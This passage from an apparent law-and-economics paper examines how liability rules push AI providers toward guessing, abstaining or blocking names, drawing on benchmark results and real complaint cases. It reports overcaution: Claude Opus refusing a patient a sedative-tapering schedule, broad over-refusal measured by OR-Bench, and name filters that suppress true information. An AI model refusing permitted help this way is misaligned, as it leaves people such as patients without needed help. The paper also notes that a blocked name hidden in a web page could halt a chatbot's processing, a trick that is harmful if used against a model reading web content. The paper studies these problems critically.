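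Developers can train models to choose better between answering and declining. In *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, He, He and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to follow a confidence target stated by the user. As the target rose from 10% to 90%, abstention rose from about 19% to 49%, and accuracy on the answered questions rose from about 68% to 81%, still short of the 90% target. Some commercial systems also abstain sensibly. In a simulated police investigation, *Kierston & KierstonBench* (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-6 models abstained on shooting cases in which every model that answered lost points. But GPT-6 Luna abstained more than any other model and was less accurate than the best ones, and GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Sol also declined a task that most models solved. Each model attempted each task only once.

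Confidence is only weakly linked to accuracy, which is a good reason not to expect providers to respond precisely to a change in damages from, say, 8 to 10. This does not excuse providers for giving an answer when they have clear evidence that it is doubtful, such as linked pages that never mention the person accused.

### What each rule is likely to do

Under a fault rule tied to an industry standard, a provider that meets the standard expects to pay almost nothing. In the campus case, it will invest up to the standard and then let its system answer nearly every question. The possibility of court errors makes providers somewhat more cautious. Shavell's 2008 survey cites work by Craswell and Calfee showing that uncertainty about the standard can lead companies to take excessive care. If a careful provider still has a 10% chance of having to pay for harm of 10, it expects to pay 1, and its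 system will answer only when the probability of being correct is at least one third, instead of at any probability. In the dose case, the standard is higher and the harm much greater, so even a small chance of an adverse ruling may persuade a general chatbot's provider to refuse all questions about doses.

American law gives the student's provider even less reason to worry. *Negligent Misrepresentation as Contract* (2011) discusses a Google search engine that misdated a news story. Nobody was liable for the resulting financial losses, whereas the same carelessness would have led to mass litigation if it had caused comparable physical harm.

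Under a notice-and-correction rule, a provider can expect to pay almost nothing until someone complains, after which the expected payment to that person rises sharply. Before a complaint, the provider therefore has no reason to decline to answer. Raising damages, which economists often recommend when injurers are hard to catch, does not solve this problem. Shavell's rule divides the harm by the probability of having to pay, so it would set damages at about 33 times the harm if only 3% of victims complain. But under a notice rule, a provider that responds promptly to those 3% owes them nothing.

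After a complaint, a provider may be tempted to block the person's name instead of fixing the error. Suppose users ask about the man in the conviction case 100 times a year, and it would cost 500 to stop the system confusing him with a namesake. Correct answers would be worth 1,000 to users but only 200 to the provider, so it blocks his name. If the same repair would also fix the answers about two other people with similar complaints and equally many searches, it would be worth 600 to the provider, more than it costs. Courts could encourage such repairs by holding that a name filter is not an adequate correction if it also blocks accurate information.

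Under own-statement liability, as the Munich court applied it, a provider mainly risks legal costs before a court order, since an injunction without proof of fault brings the victim no damages. After the order, repeating the allegation can cost up to €250,000. If a summary earns one cent and repeating the allegation would cost only €1,000, the provider has to be more than 99.99% sure of the allegation before repeating it, so in practice the provider will suppress it. This liability should encourage providers to compare accusations with the linked pages and leave out those they can't confirm.

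Blanket refusal does less damage in search than in a chatbot, because search users still have the links. If the links already give the employer most of what he needs, a correct summary may add only 2 to their value instead of 10. Society's threshold for an accusation that could cause harm of 10 then rises to 0.83, the same as that of a provider that pays for all the harm. Users of a stand-alone chatbot have no list of links, so the same rule could deprive them of useful answers more often.

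In the refund case, the shop is liable for its chatbot's answers and can prevent most errors cheaply by limiting the chatbot to quoting its return policy. It may also have the chatbot refuse unrelated questions, which does little harm if staff can answer them. The system's developer, however, has less reason to improve it. De Chiara and colleagues find that holding the business that uses an AI system liable gives it the right incentive to check the output, but gives the developer no incentive to invest in accuracy. In their model, holding the business liable is worthwhile only if its checking matters enough. They conclude that the developer should be liable instead once the technology is accurate enough.

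Product liability affects the dose case most. Suppose a wrong dose does harm of 100 and a correct one brings the parent a benefit of 10. An app that is 95% accurate would then do more good than harm by answering, but a provider that gains 2 from each correct answer and pays for all the harm would lose an average of 3.1 per answer, so it would decline. If looking the dose up in a published table raises accuracy to 99.5%, the provider earns an average of 1.49 per answer before paying for the lookup, so it will pay for the lookup if it costs less than that. Strict liability therefore leads the provider either to build the table into the app or to refuse, and refusals should be less common when the safeguard is cheaper. A paid health app can also pass part of the cost on to its users, which a free chatbot cannot do.

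These incentives depend on the provider being able to pay. Shavell calls a company whose assets do not cover the harm it causes "judgment-proof". A start-up that could pay only 5 of the 100 would answer when its probability of being right was at least 0.71, although society's threshold is 0.91. Insurance might help if premiums depend on the app's accuracy. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) argues that a company that supplies a model to others does not receive all the benefits of making it safer, so the developer of the underlying model may also invest too little in safety. The EU's product rules add nothing to the expected payment in the campus, refund and conviction cases, because they do not cover those losses.

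American defamation law works more like a fault rule with a notice rule added. A provider has reason to invest in safeguards that it can describe to a jury and to adopt checks that its competitors use. Until someone complains, it has little reason to abstain from statements about public figures, who have to prove actual malice. This has an economic justification. If a correct answer about a politician is worth 50 to the public and a false one does 10 in harm, a provider that earns 2 should expect to pay only 0.4, because it receives 4% of the benefit and should bear 4% of the harm. Bar-Gill and Hamdani note that their distinction between stories with high and low public benefit resembles the law's distinction between public and private figures.

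Even an unsuccessful lawsuit costs the provider money. *How Does the First Amendment Govern Liability for AI*, an article from Middle Tennessee State University, argues that the chilling effect is stronger for AI developers than for newspapers because no developer can review every sentence. This gives providers more reason to filter names and subjects, which is cheap and works in advance, than to withdraw their chatbots. *The Economics of Libel Litigation* observes that newspapers can similarly refuse risky stories and stay in business, especially if they have no local competitor. If a private individual sues over a conviction the chatbot invented, the provider is therefore likely to block his name.

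A cap on refusals makes it costly to decline. If each refusal costs the provider r, answering is worthwhile when p is at least (L − r)/(b + L). For the provider that pays for all the harm, a cost of 4 per refusal would lower the threshold from 0.83 to 0.5, the best level for society. For the provider that expects to pay 0.5, a cost of 0.5 would lower the threshold from 0.2 to zero, so its system would answer everything. A cap therefore helps only if errors are already expensive for the provider, and alone it gives no reason to invest in accuracy. China's 5% limit applies only to a set of test questions on well-known subjects, so it would not change the answers in any of the four cases. It should, however, deter providers of general chatbots from having them refuse whole political or historical topics.

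### Competition and the cost of refusing

One objection is that competition already prevents excessive refusal, because users who get no answer go elsewhere. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026), a study of how users react to refusals, partly supports this, suggesting that users may prefer an answer even when it is less reliable. Explaining a refusal made users more satisfied when refusals were rare but not when they were frequent.

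The risk of losing users lowers the threshold for answering, just as a regulator's cap does. That risk should be high if a chatbot refuses questions about recipes or homework, and close to zero if it refuses questions about one private person, since hardly anyone changes chatbots because theirs won't discuss a local lawyer. Competition is therefore likely to prevent blanket refusals on popular subjects but not on obscure people.

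If providers pay little for their errors, competition encourages them to guess more. Users notice a refusal at once but may never learn that an answer was false, so a provider that declines more often than its competitors loses customers before anyone sees the benefit. A liability rule that applies to all providers reduces this disadvantage, because competitors that guess would have to pay for their errors. This strengthens the case for making providers pay for errors that users can't detect.

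### Protecting answers that state their uncertainty

Giving providers a defence when they attach a warning to a specific doubtful answer could lead their systems to answer some questions they would otherwise decline. If an answer is 60% likely to be right, a provider that pays for all the harm loses 2.8 on average by stating it plainly, so its system declines. When the system states its doubt and users check before acting, a correct answer might be worth 5 to the user and 1 to the provider, while a wrong one does harm of only 1. A provider that pays for that remaining harm gains 0.2 on average, so its system answers. Society gains 2.6 on average, compared with 2 from a plain answer and 0 from a refusal.

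The protection should be partial. If the provider paid nothing for wrong answers marked as doubtful, it would gain from giving a marked answer with only a 5% chance of being right, even though that answer would cost society 0.7. Courts or regulators would also need to know that the stated doubt is reliable. Kalai and colleagues suggest auditing systems by comparing their accuracy and error rates at different confidence targets. A provider whose answers are right 81% of the time when the target is 90% could get protection for a claim of 80% but not for one of 90%.

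Without such protection, providers have little commercial reason to express doubt, because users in the study of refusals were more satisfied with systems that seemed confident. The protection suits the campus case, where the student can check the address on the college's website, but not the conviction case, where an employer who reads that an applicant "may have been convicted of fraud" may reject him without checking. Because the harm falls on someone other than the person who reads the warning, a system should normally decline to answer when it is unsure whether an accusation against a private person is true.

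### Deciding which losses count

Other proposals would change the kinds of harm that providers pay for. Ramakrishnan, in the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, would extend the duty of care in negligence to economic and emotional injury when a model's behaviour closely resembles serious human wrongdoing. Ramakrishnan would also let some plaintiffs reach a jury without further evidence of carelessness, for example when a system clearly violates legitimate expectations of safety. These changes would help the child in the dose case, but probably not the student in the campus case, because giving a wrong address hardly resembles serious wrongdoing. They would avoid the many small claims that make courts reluctant to compensate for economic loss, but would also leave the provider with little reason to stop its system from inventing campuses.

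The Volokh Conspiracy sets out the opposite argument, that liability for negligent design should cover physical injury and property damage but not harm to reputation, because physical injuries are more serious. This rule would reduce blanket refusals to answer questions about people, but it would also remove most of the incentive to prevent false accusations, whose victims have no contract with the provider and no chance to check the output. Limiting damages for statements about public figures, where the public gains most from answers, seems a better way to protect useful speech than removing liability for harm to anyone's reputation.

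### Stricter care in medicine and law

Medicine calls for stricter care because errors can do more harm, but a correct answer can also bring a very large benefit. *IatroBench* (Gringras, 2026) describes a patient who has taken the sedative alprazolam for three years. His psychiatrist has retired, his GP will not prescribe the drug, and he has ten days of pills left and a six-week wait for an appointment. Stopping suddenly can cause seizures. In all five trials, Claude Opus refused to give the patient a schedule for reducing the dose, though it warned him of the danger and suggested ways to get a temporary prescription. When a psychiatrist asked, it gave a schedule every time.

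A provider that expects to pay for a harmful schedule but not for a seizure after a refusal has a reason to train its system to refuse. Gringras compares this with defensive medicine, in which doctors order unnecessary tests because they fear being sued for omitting one, and argues that a system penalized heavily for errors and hardly at all for omissions will refuse. *First, do NOHARM* (2025), a test of medical AI advice, found that most of the potential harm came from omissions. A higher standard of care that applies only to wrong answers could therefore leave patients worse off, especially those who cannot see a doctor.

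One remedy is to make providers liable for harmful refusals too. In *Defensive AI* (2026), Gringras argues that American law may already allow this. A provider that undertakes to help someone with their health may be liable if its system recognises a dangerous condition and withholds the finding, or a court could treat the withholding as a design defect. However, the patient would struggle to prove that a schedule would have prevented the seizure. A general right to sue over refusals would also push providers back towards guessing. A narrower duty would be easier to apply. In an emergency, the system would have to state the danger, give established safety information and explain how to get help. Providers could still have it decline to give a dose it could not check.

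Liability for answers to legal questions should similarly depend on who is asking. A lawyer who asks for precedents can look them up, so it makes sense to hold the lawyer responsible for filing invented ones. A tenant who asks how long she has to contest an eviction may have no practical way to check the answer, and she could lose her home if the date is wrong. De Chiara and colleagues consider a rule under which a professional who checks an AI system's output is no longer liable, and the developer pays for any remaining harm. In law, that rule would give lawyers a reason to check and developers a reason to reduce the errors that checking misses. When a tenant asks, the provider would have to look up the deadline, or decline to answer and refer her to someone who could confirm it.

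## What measurements and provider behaviour show about errors and refusals

Public tests of language models and providers' responses to complaints offer a partial check on these predictions. The tests measure how often models make errors and how often they refuse to answer, though both rates also depend on factors other than the law.

### Counting wrong answers and declined answers together

In September 2025 OpenAI compared two of its models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions that each have one right answer. The older model, o4-mini, declined 1% of the questions, got 24% right and got 75% wrong. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini declined 52%, got 22% right and got 26% wrong. o4-mini ranks slightly higher on accuracy, although it gave almost three times as many false answers.

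A newer test, AA-Omniscience, scores a model by the percentage of questions it gets right minus the percentage it gets wrong, with no penalty for declining. According to *AA-Omniscience* (2025), the paper that introduced the test, this brings the score closer to a model's usefulness in practice. The questions cover business, law, health, science, the humanities and software, and models answer without searching the web. By the formula of Kalai and colleagues, deducting one point for a wrong answer matches a confidence target of 50%, so the test rewards a model for answering whenever it is more than half sure, which would be far too low a bar for accusing someone of fraud.

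When the test appeared, Artificial Analysis (2025), the company that runs it, found that all but three models were more likely to hallucinate than to answer correctly. Scores have since risen a great deal. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a harder version introduced in October 2026, ranks Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first with 54, followed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Across 86 models, scores were almost identical on the published and secret questions, so there is little sign that developers trained on the published ones.

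The table breaks down the net scores per 100 questions. The figures for Gemini 4 Carbon are approximate, calculated from its net score and hallucination rate.

| Test and model | Right | Wrong | Declined or only partly answered | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA, o4-mini | 24 | 75 | 1 | −51 |
| SimpleQA, gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22 | 26 | 52 | −4 |
| AA-Omniscience v1.1, Claude Fable 5.1 | 68 | 22 | 10 | 46 |
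| AA-Omniscience v1.1, Gemini 4 Carbon | 59 | 5 | 36 | 54 |

Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy of any model on the test. Gemini 4 Carbon gives about nine fewer right answers and about 17 fewer wrong ones, so it is the better choice when a wrong answer does more than roughly half as much harm as a right answer does good.

Artificial Analysis defines the "hallucination rate" as the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not get right, so a rate of 50% does not mean that half of all its answers are false. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest rate, 4%, but is not among the top three on net score. It can therefore have answered at most about 48% of the questions correctly, and it must have declined many of the rest.

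Two Anthropic releases show that accuracy and hallucination rate can each mislead when read alone. According to Artificial Analysis (2026), Claude Fable 5.1 raised accuracy from its predecessor's 65.4% to 67.2%, but its hallucination rate rose from 63.6% to 72.6%. It gave about two more right answers and two more wrong ones per 100 questions, so its net score did not change. If the test deducted three points per error, which matches a confidence target of 75%, the newer model would have scored lower, at about −4 against −1. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* reports that Claude Opus 5's hallucination rate rose 14 points to 50% because it answered more often when uncertain, yet its net score was 7 points higher than that of Claude Opus 4.8.

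Developers now have a commercial reason to care about these numbers. Artificial Analysis also publishes an overall index of model quality, in which accuracy on this test counts for 10% and avoiding hallucination for 5%. Wrong guesses therefore lower a model's place in a ranking that developers compete on. This pressure has nothing to do with liability, so anyone measuring the law's effect has to account for it separately.

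### Whether models decline the right questions

Abstention helps users only if the model declines the questions it would have got wrong. *Know2Guess* (2026) measures this by mixing questions a model should answer with questions it should decline. Alibaba's Qwen3-8B declined every question it should have declined, but also 36% of those it should have answered. Qwen3.5-9B, also from Alibaba, declined 92% of the questions it should have declined and only 6% of those it should have answered, and had the highest overall reliability in the test. Meta's Llama-3-8B declined only 11% of the questions it should have declined.

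*PhantomBench* (2026) tested models on terms and entities that do not exist. On average, six models made something up 33.4% of the time when asked what such a thing meant, but 16.2% of the time when asked whether it existed. Baidu's system made a similar mistake in Nanjing when it was asked how many years the lawyer had been sentenced to and gave a prison term. Google's Gemma 3 had the highest hallucination rate of the six, at 73.3%, while the rate for Llama 3.1 8B was only 7.3%. But models that abstained more on invented concepts also tended to abstain more on real ones, so their low error rates may partly reflect a reluctance to answer.

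These models are small and far weaker than those behind the leading chatbots, so the percentages are a poor guide to what a user would encounter today. The method is more useful in court, where a provider's expert who reports a low error rate should also have to report how many answerable questions the system declined.

### Chinese and American models

In *Beware AI's Tall Tales*, Jiang, Lu and colleagues (2025) at the University of Hong Kong tested 37 Chinese and American models in Chinese on getting facts right and staying faithful to the instructions and texts they received. Some factual questions contained a trap. One asked for the line before the opening line of a famous Tang poem, and a model gave a line from later in the poem instead of pointing out that there was none.

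OpenAI's GPT-5 in its "thinking" mode came first overall with 86 out of 100, and ByteDance's Doubao 1.5 Pro was the best Chinese model with 73. The factual scores published by Jiang and colleagues average about 54 for the 14 American models and 41 for the 23 Chinese ones. The ranges overlap widely. Doubao's thinking mode scored 60 on facts, more than OpenAI's o3 (49) and about twice as much as Grok 3's thinking mode (29). The test has no separate category for abstention, so low scores don't distinguish models that guessed from models that declined to answer.

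A newer comparison, Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (April 2026), uses the earlier version of AA-Omniscience, which does penalise guessing. Three leading Chinese models scored −10 (DeepSeek V4 Pro), +4 (Xiaomi's MiMo V2.5 Pro) and +6 (Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6). The American models it listed scored +20 (GPT-5.5), +26 (Claude Opus 4.7) and +33 (Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview).

Differences in funding, training data and design could explain this gap without any effect from tort law, so it would be a mistake to credit American law with it. The three Chinese models are 16 points apart although their developers answer to the same courts and regulators, and the American models are 13 points apart. The Chinese models in this comparison are also all open-weight, meaning anyone can download them, while the American ones are proprietary.

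### Refusals that have nothing to do with doubt

A model can also decline a question it could answer correctly. Chinese models do this on political subjects, and a test that records only "not attempted" does not distinguish these refusals from those due to uncertainty.

Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political Censorship in Large Language Models Originating from China*, put 145 questions about Chinese politics to Chinese and American models. DeepSeek and Baidu's Ernie Bot refused roughly a third, while OpenAI's and Meta's models refused fewer than 3%. The Chinese models also gave shorter and less accurate answers, so refusing some questions on a subject evidently doesn't stop a model from inventing answers to others. One described Liu Xiaobo, the dissident who won the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist.

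The testing company Promptfoo got a much higher figure in January 2025, when DeepSeek-R1 refused about 85% of its 1,360 prompts. The two figures do not conflict, because Promptfoo wrote its prompts to touch on sensitive subjects. Neither figure shows that a provider broke China's 5% limit on refusals, because a model must probably refuse many such questions.

Some evidence suggests that missing information was not the main reason DeepSeek-R1 failed to answer politically sensitive questions. In February 2025 the search company Perplexity released a version it had retrained to answer them, and reported that the model's mathematics and reasoning scores stayed about the same. But the retraining also supplied factual answers, so it doesn't prove that the original model already contained all that information.

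American models refuse too, mostly on safety grounds. *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) contains 80,000 prompts that sound dangerous but are harmless. Across 32 models, those that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, with a rank correlation of nearly 0.9. The problem persists in better models. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, Claude Fable 5 scored 93.18% on a set of graduate-level science questions, but counting its safety refusals as failures lowered its score to 55.56% and its rank from second to 94th.

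Anthropic has since used a milder response than refusal. When a request triggers a safety filter, Anthropic by default passes it to another Claude model. In the tests of Fable 5.1, these substitutes produced about 4% of the output. A provider worried about liability for medical answers could similarly send questions about doses to a system that only quotes a published table.

### How often Google's AI Overviews are wrong

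Search summaries need separate measurement because they draw on web pages. *German court holds Google liable for false AI Overview answers* (Bonk, 2026) mentions a study that found Google's AI Overviews regularly contained errors and made claims their cited sources did not support.

In April 2026 the New York Times published a test of Google's AI Overviews by the start-up Oumi, which had run the 4,326 SimpleQA questions through Google search. AI Overviews were right 85% of the time in October 2025 and 91% in February 2026, after Google had moved them to a newer model. Over the same months, the share of correct answers that the linked pages did not fully support rose from 37% to 56%. Google objected that the test had flaws and did not reflect what people search for.

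Oumi's results suggest that overviews were becoming more accurate but less traceable to the pages they link. The second trend matters more for liability, because under the reasoning of the Munich and Berlin courts, a provider is in a much weaker position if its text goes beyond the linked pages. The questions concern documented facts with settled answers, so the results are weak evidence of how overviews err about private individuals, such as the man in the conviction case.

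*Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,508 real searches about pregnancy and baby care. When a results page showed both an overview and a featured snippet (an extract from one website), the two were inconsistent in 33% of cases. This is not the overviews' error rate, since the snippet may have been the wrong one. Only 11% of the overviews contained a medical safeguard, such as advice to consult a doctor.

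### What providers did when someone complained

In late 2024 ChatGPT users noticed that the system stopped with an error message whenever it was about to write "David Mayer". The same happened with several other names, including Brian Hood, the Australian whistleblower; Jonathan Turley, an American law professor whom ChatGPT had falsely accused of sexual harassment; and Guido Scorza, a member of Italy's data protection authority who had publicly objected to OpenAI's use of his data. OpenAI said that one of its tools had flagged "David Mayer" by mistake, and removed that block. ChatGPT refused to write the other names in any context, so anyone could stop it from processing a web page by hiding one of them in the page.

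In late October 2025, Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee wrote to Google that Gemma, its family of open models, had invented a rape allegation against her. Within days Google removed Gemma from AI Studio, a website where people can try its models. It said Gemma was a tool for developers and was never intended for factual questions from consumers. Developers could still use Gemma through a programming interface, and copies already downloaded kept working. The withdrawal meant fewer people would see such errors, but it didn't correct any of them, which is consistent with the high rate in *PhantomBench*.

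In January 2026 The Guardian reported that Google's AI Overviews gave misleading medical information, including normal ranges for liver blood tests that ignored the patient's age and sex. A seriously ill person could have read them and concluded that nothing was wrong. Google stopped showing overviews entirely for two of the searches, though users still had the ordinary links. The Guardian found that slightly different wordings still produced overviews.

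Some providers corrected the false statements and let the system keep answering, as with Google's overviews about the Munich publishers and ChatGPT's account of Arve Hjalmar Holmen. Only Google's correction clearly followed from a complaint. Other providers blocked answers instead, as with Martin Bernklau in Copilot and Li Xiaoliang in Wenxin.

These cases fit the prediction that a provider will block a rarely searched name rather than fix the cause of the error, but they are a poor sample. They became known because a victim, a senator or a newspaper pursued them. When a provider quietly fixes an error after a complaint, nobody writes about it, so corrections are probably more common than this list suggests.

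It is also too early to know what the Munich ruling changed. The Aachen case is discouraging, since Google refused the doctor's complaint three months after the Munich judgment. The refusal shows that the ruling had not made correction automatic, but one case can't establish how Google treats other complaints.

### What copyright notices did to lawful content

Copyright law offers older evidence on notice rules. Since 1998, American online services have been able to keep their safe harbour by promptly removing material that copyright owners report. *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (Urban, Karaganis and Schofield, 2016) examined a sample drawn from more than 108 million removal requests, most of them sent to Google's search engine. In 4.2% of requests, the material did not match the work the sender claimed to own, and another 28.4% were of doubtful validity for other reasons. Some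 of the services interviewed admitted removing material when they were unsure, because they could lose their safe harbour if they wrongly refused a request.

In 2004, the Dutch civil rights group Bits of Freedom tested how internet providers react to copyright complaints. It put a text by the nineteenth-century author Multatuli, long in the public domain, online with ten providers, then complained to each in the name of an invented copyright owner. Seven of the ten removed the text.

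Fiala and Husovec reproduced the problem in a laboratory experiment published in 2022, in which participants played providers and authors. The providers removed too much and the authors complained too rarely. Both behaviours improved when authors could go to an independent body and providers had to pay its fee if they had wrongly removed something.

Over-removal should be less likely for AI answers, because an AI provider can rewrite a sentence, while a platform that receives a copyright notice can usually only remove the material or keep it. However, the Dutch texts had a customer who could object, whereas nobody may ever learn that a chatbot has stopped mentioning a true conviction. For AI answers, the remedy that worked in the experiment would need someone to take the author's place, perhaps a journalist or a consumer association with the right to challenge a block.

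### Isolating the effect of a liability rule

None of these tests or episodes isolates the effect of a liability rule on accuracy. Net scores on AA-Omniscience rose during a year in which the Supreme People's Court issued its Opinions and the Munich court ruled against Google, but developers were also building better models and competing in a ranking that had begun to penalise errors. In the public episodes, providers faced both legal threats and bad publicity.

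Medicine provides an example of a convincing study of liability. *Defensive Medicine* (Frakes and Gruber, 2019) compared active-duty American soldiers, who could not sue over treatment in military hospitals, with family members treated in the same hospitals, who could. Inpatient care for patients who couldn't sue cost about 5% less, with no measurable harm to their health, so some of the care that liability produced there seems to have been defensive. The comparison works because only the legal rule differs.

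The EU's new product rules allow a similar test, since they cover the dose case but not the campus case. A researcher could ask the same chatbots a fixed set of both kinds of question, from European and American accounts, several times before and after 9 December 2026. If strict liability improves accuracy, errors on doses should fall more than errors on addresses, and the difference should be larger in Europe. If it produces refusals, the chatbots should decline more dose questions instead. To tell abstention from blanket refusal, the researcher could ask the underlying model the same questions without the chatbot's filters and see which ones it gets right.

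Such a study would need about 3,200 answers before the change and 3,200 after it to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the error rate from 10% to 8%. Comparing that fall with the change in another group would take roughly twice as many answers from each group, both before and after. Companies may also release one version worldwide, which would hide the effect when comparing Europe with America but not when comparing doses with addresses. The new rules would reach different chatbots at different times, depending on when each is updated, so researchers would need to know those dates.

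A notice rule makes a randomised experiment possible. Researchers could recruit volunteers about whom a Chinese chatbot states something false and randomly assign them to three groups. The first group would send the provider an ordinary correction request, the second would send the same request with a reference to Article 7 of the Opinions, and the third would send nothing. After a month, the researchers would ask each chatbot many differently worded questions about every volunteer and record whether it still made the false statement, whether it still gave true information, and whether it now refused all questions about that person. A difference between the first two groups would be the effect of citing the law. The third group would show whether errors also fall for people who never complain.
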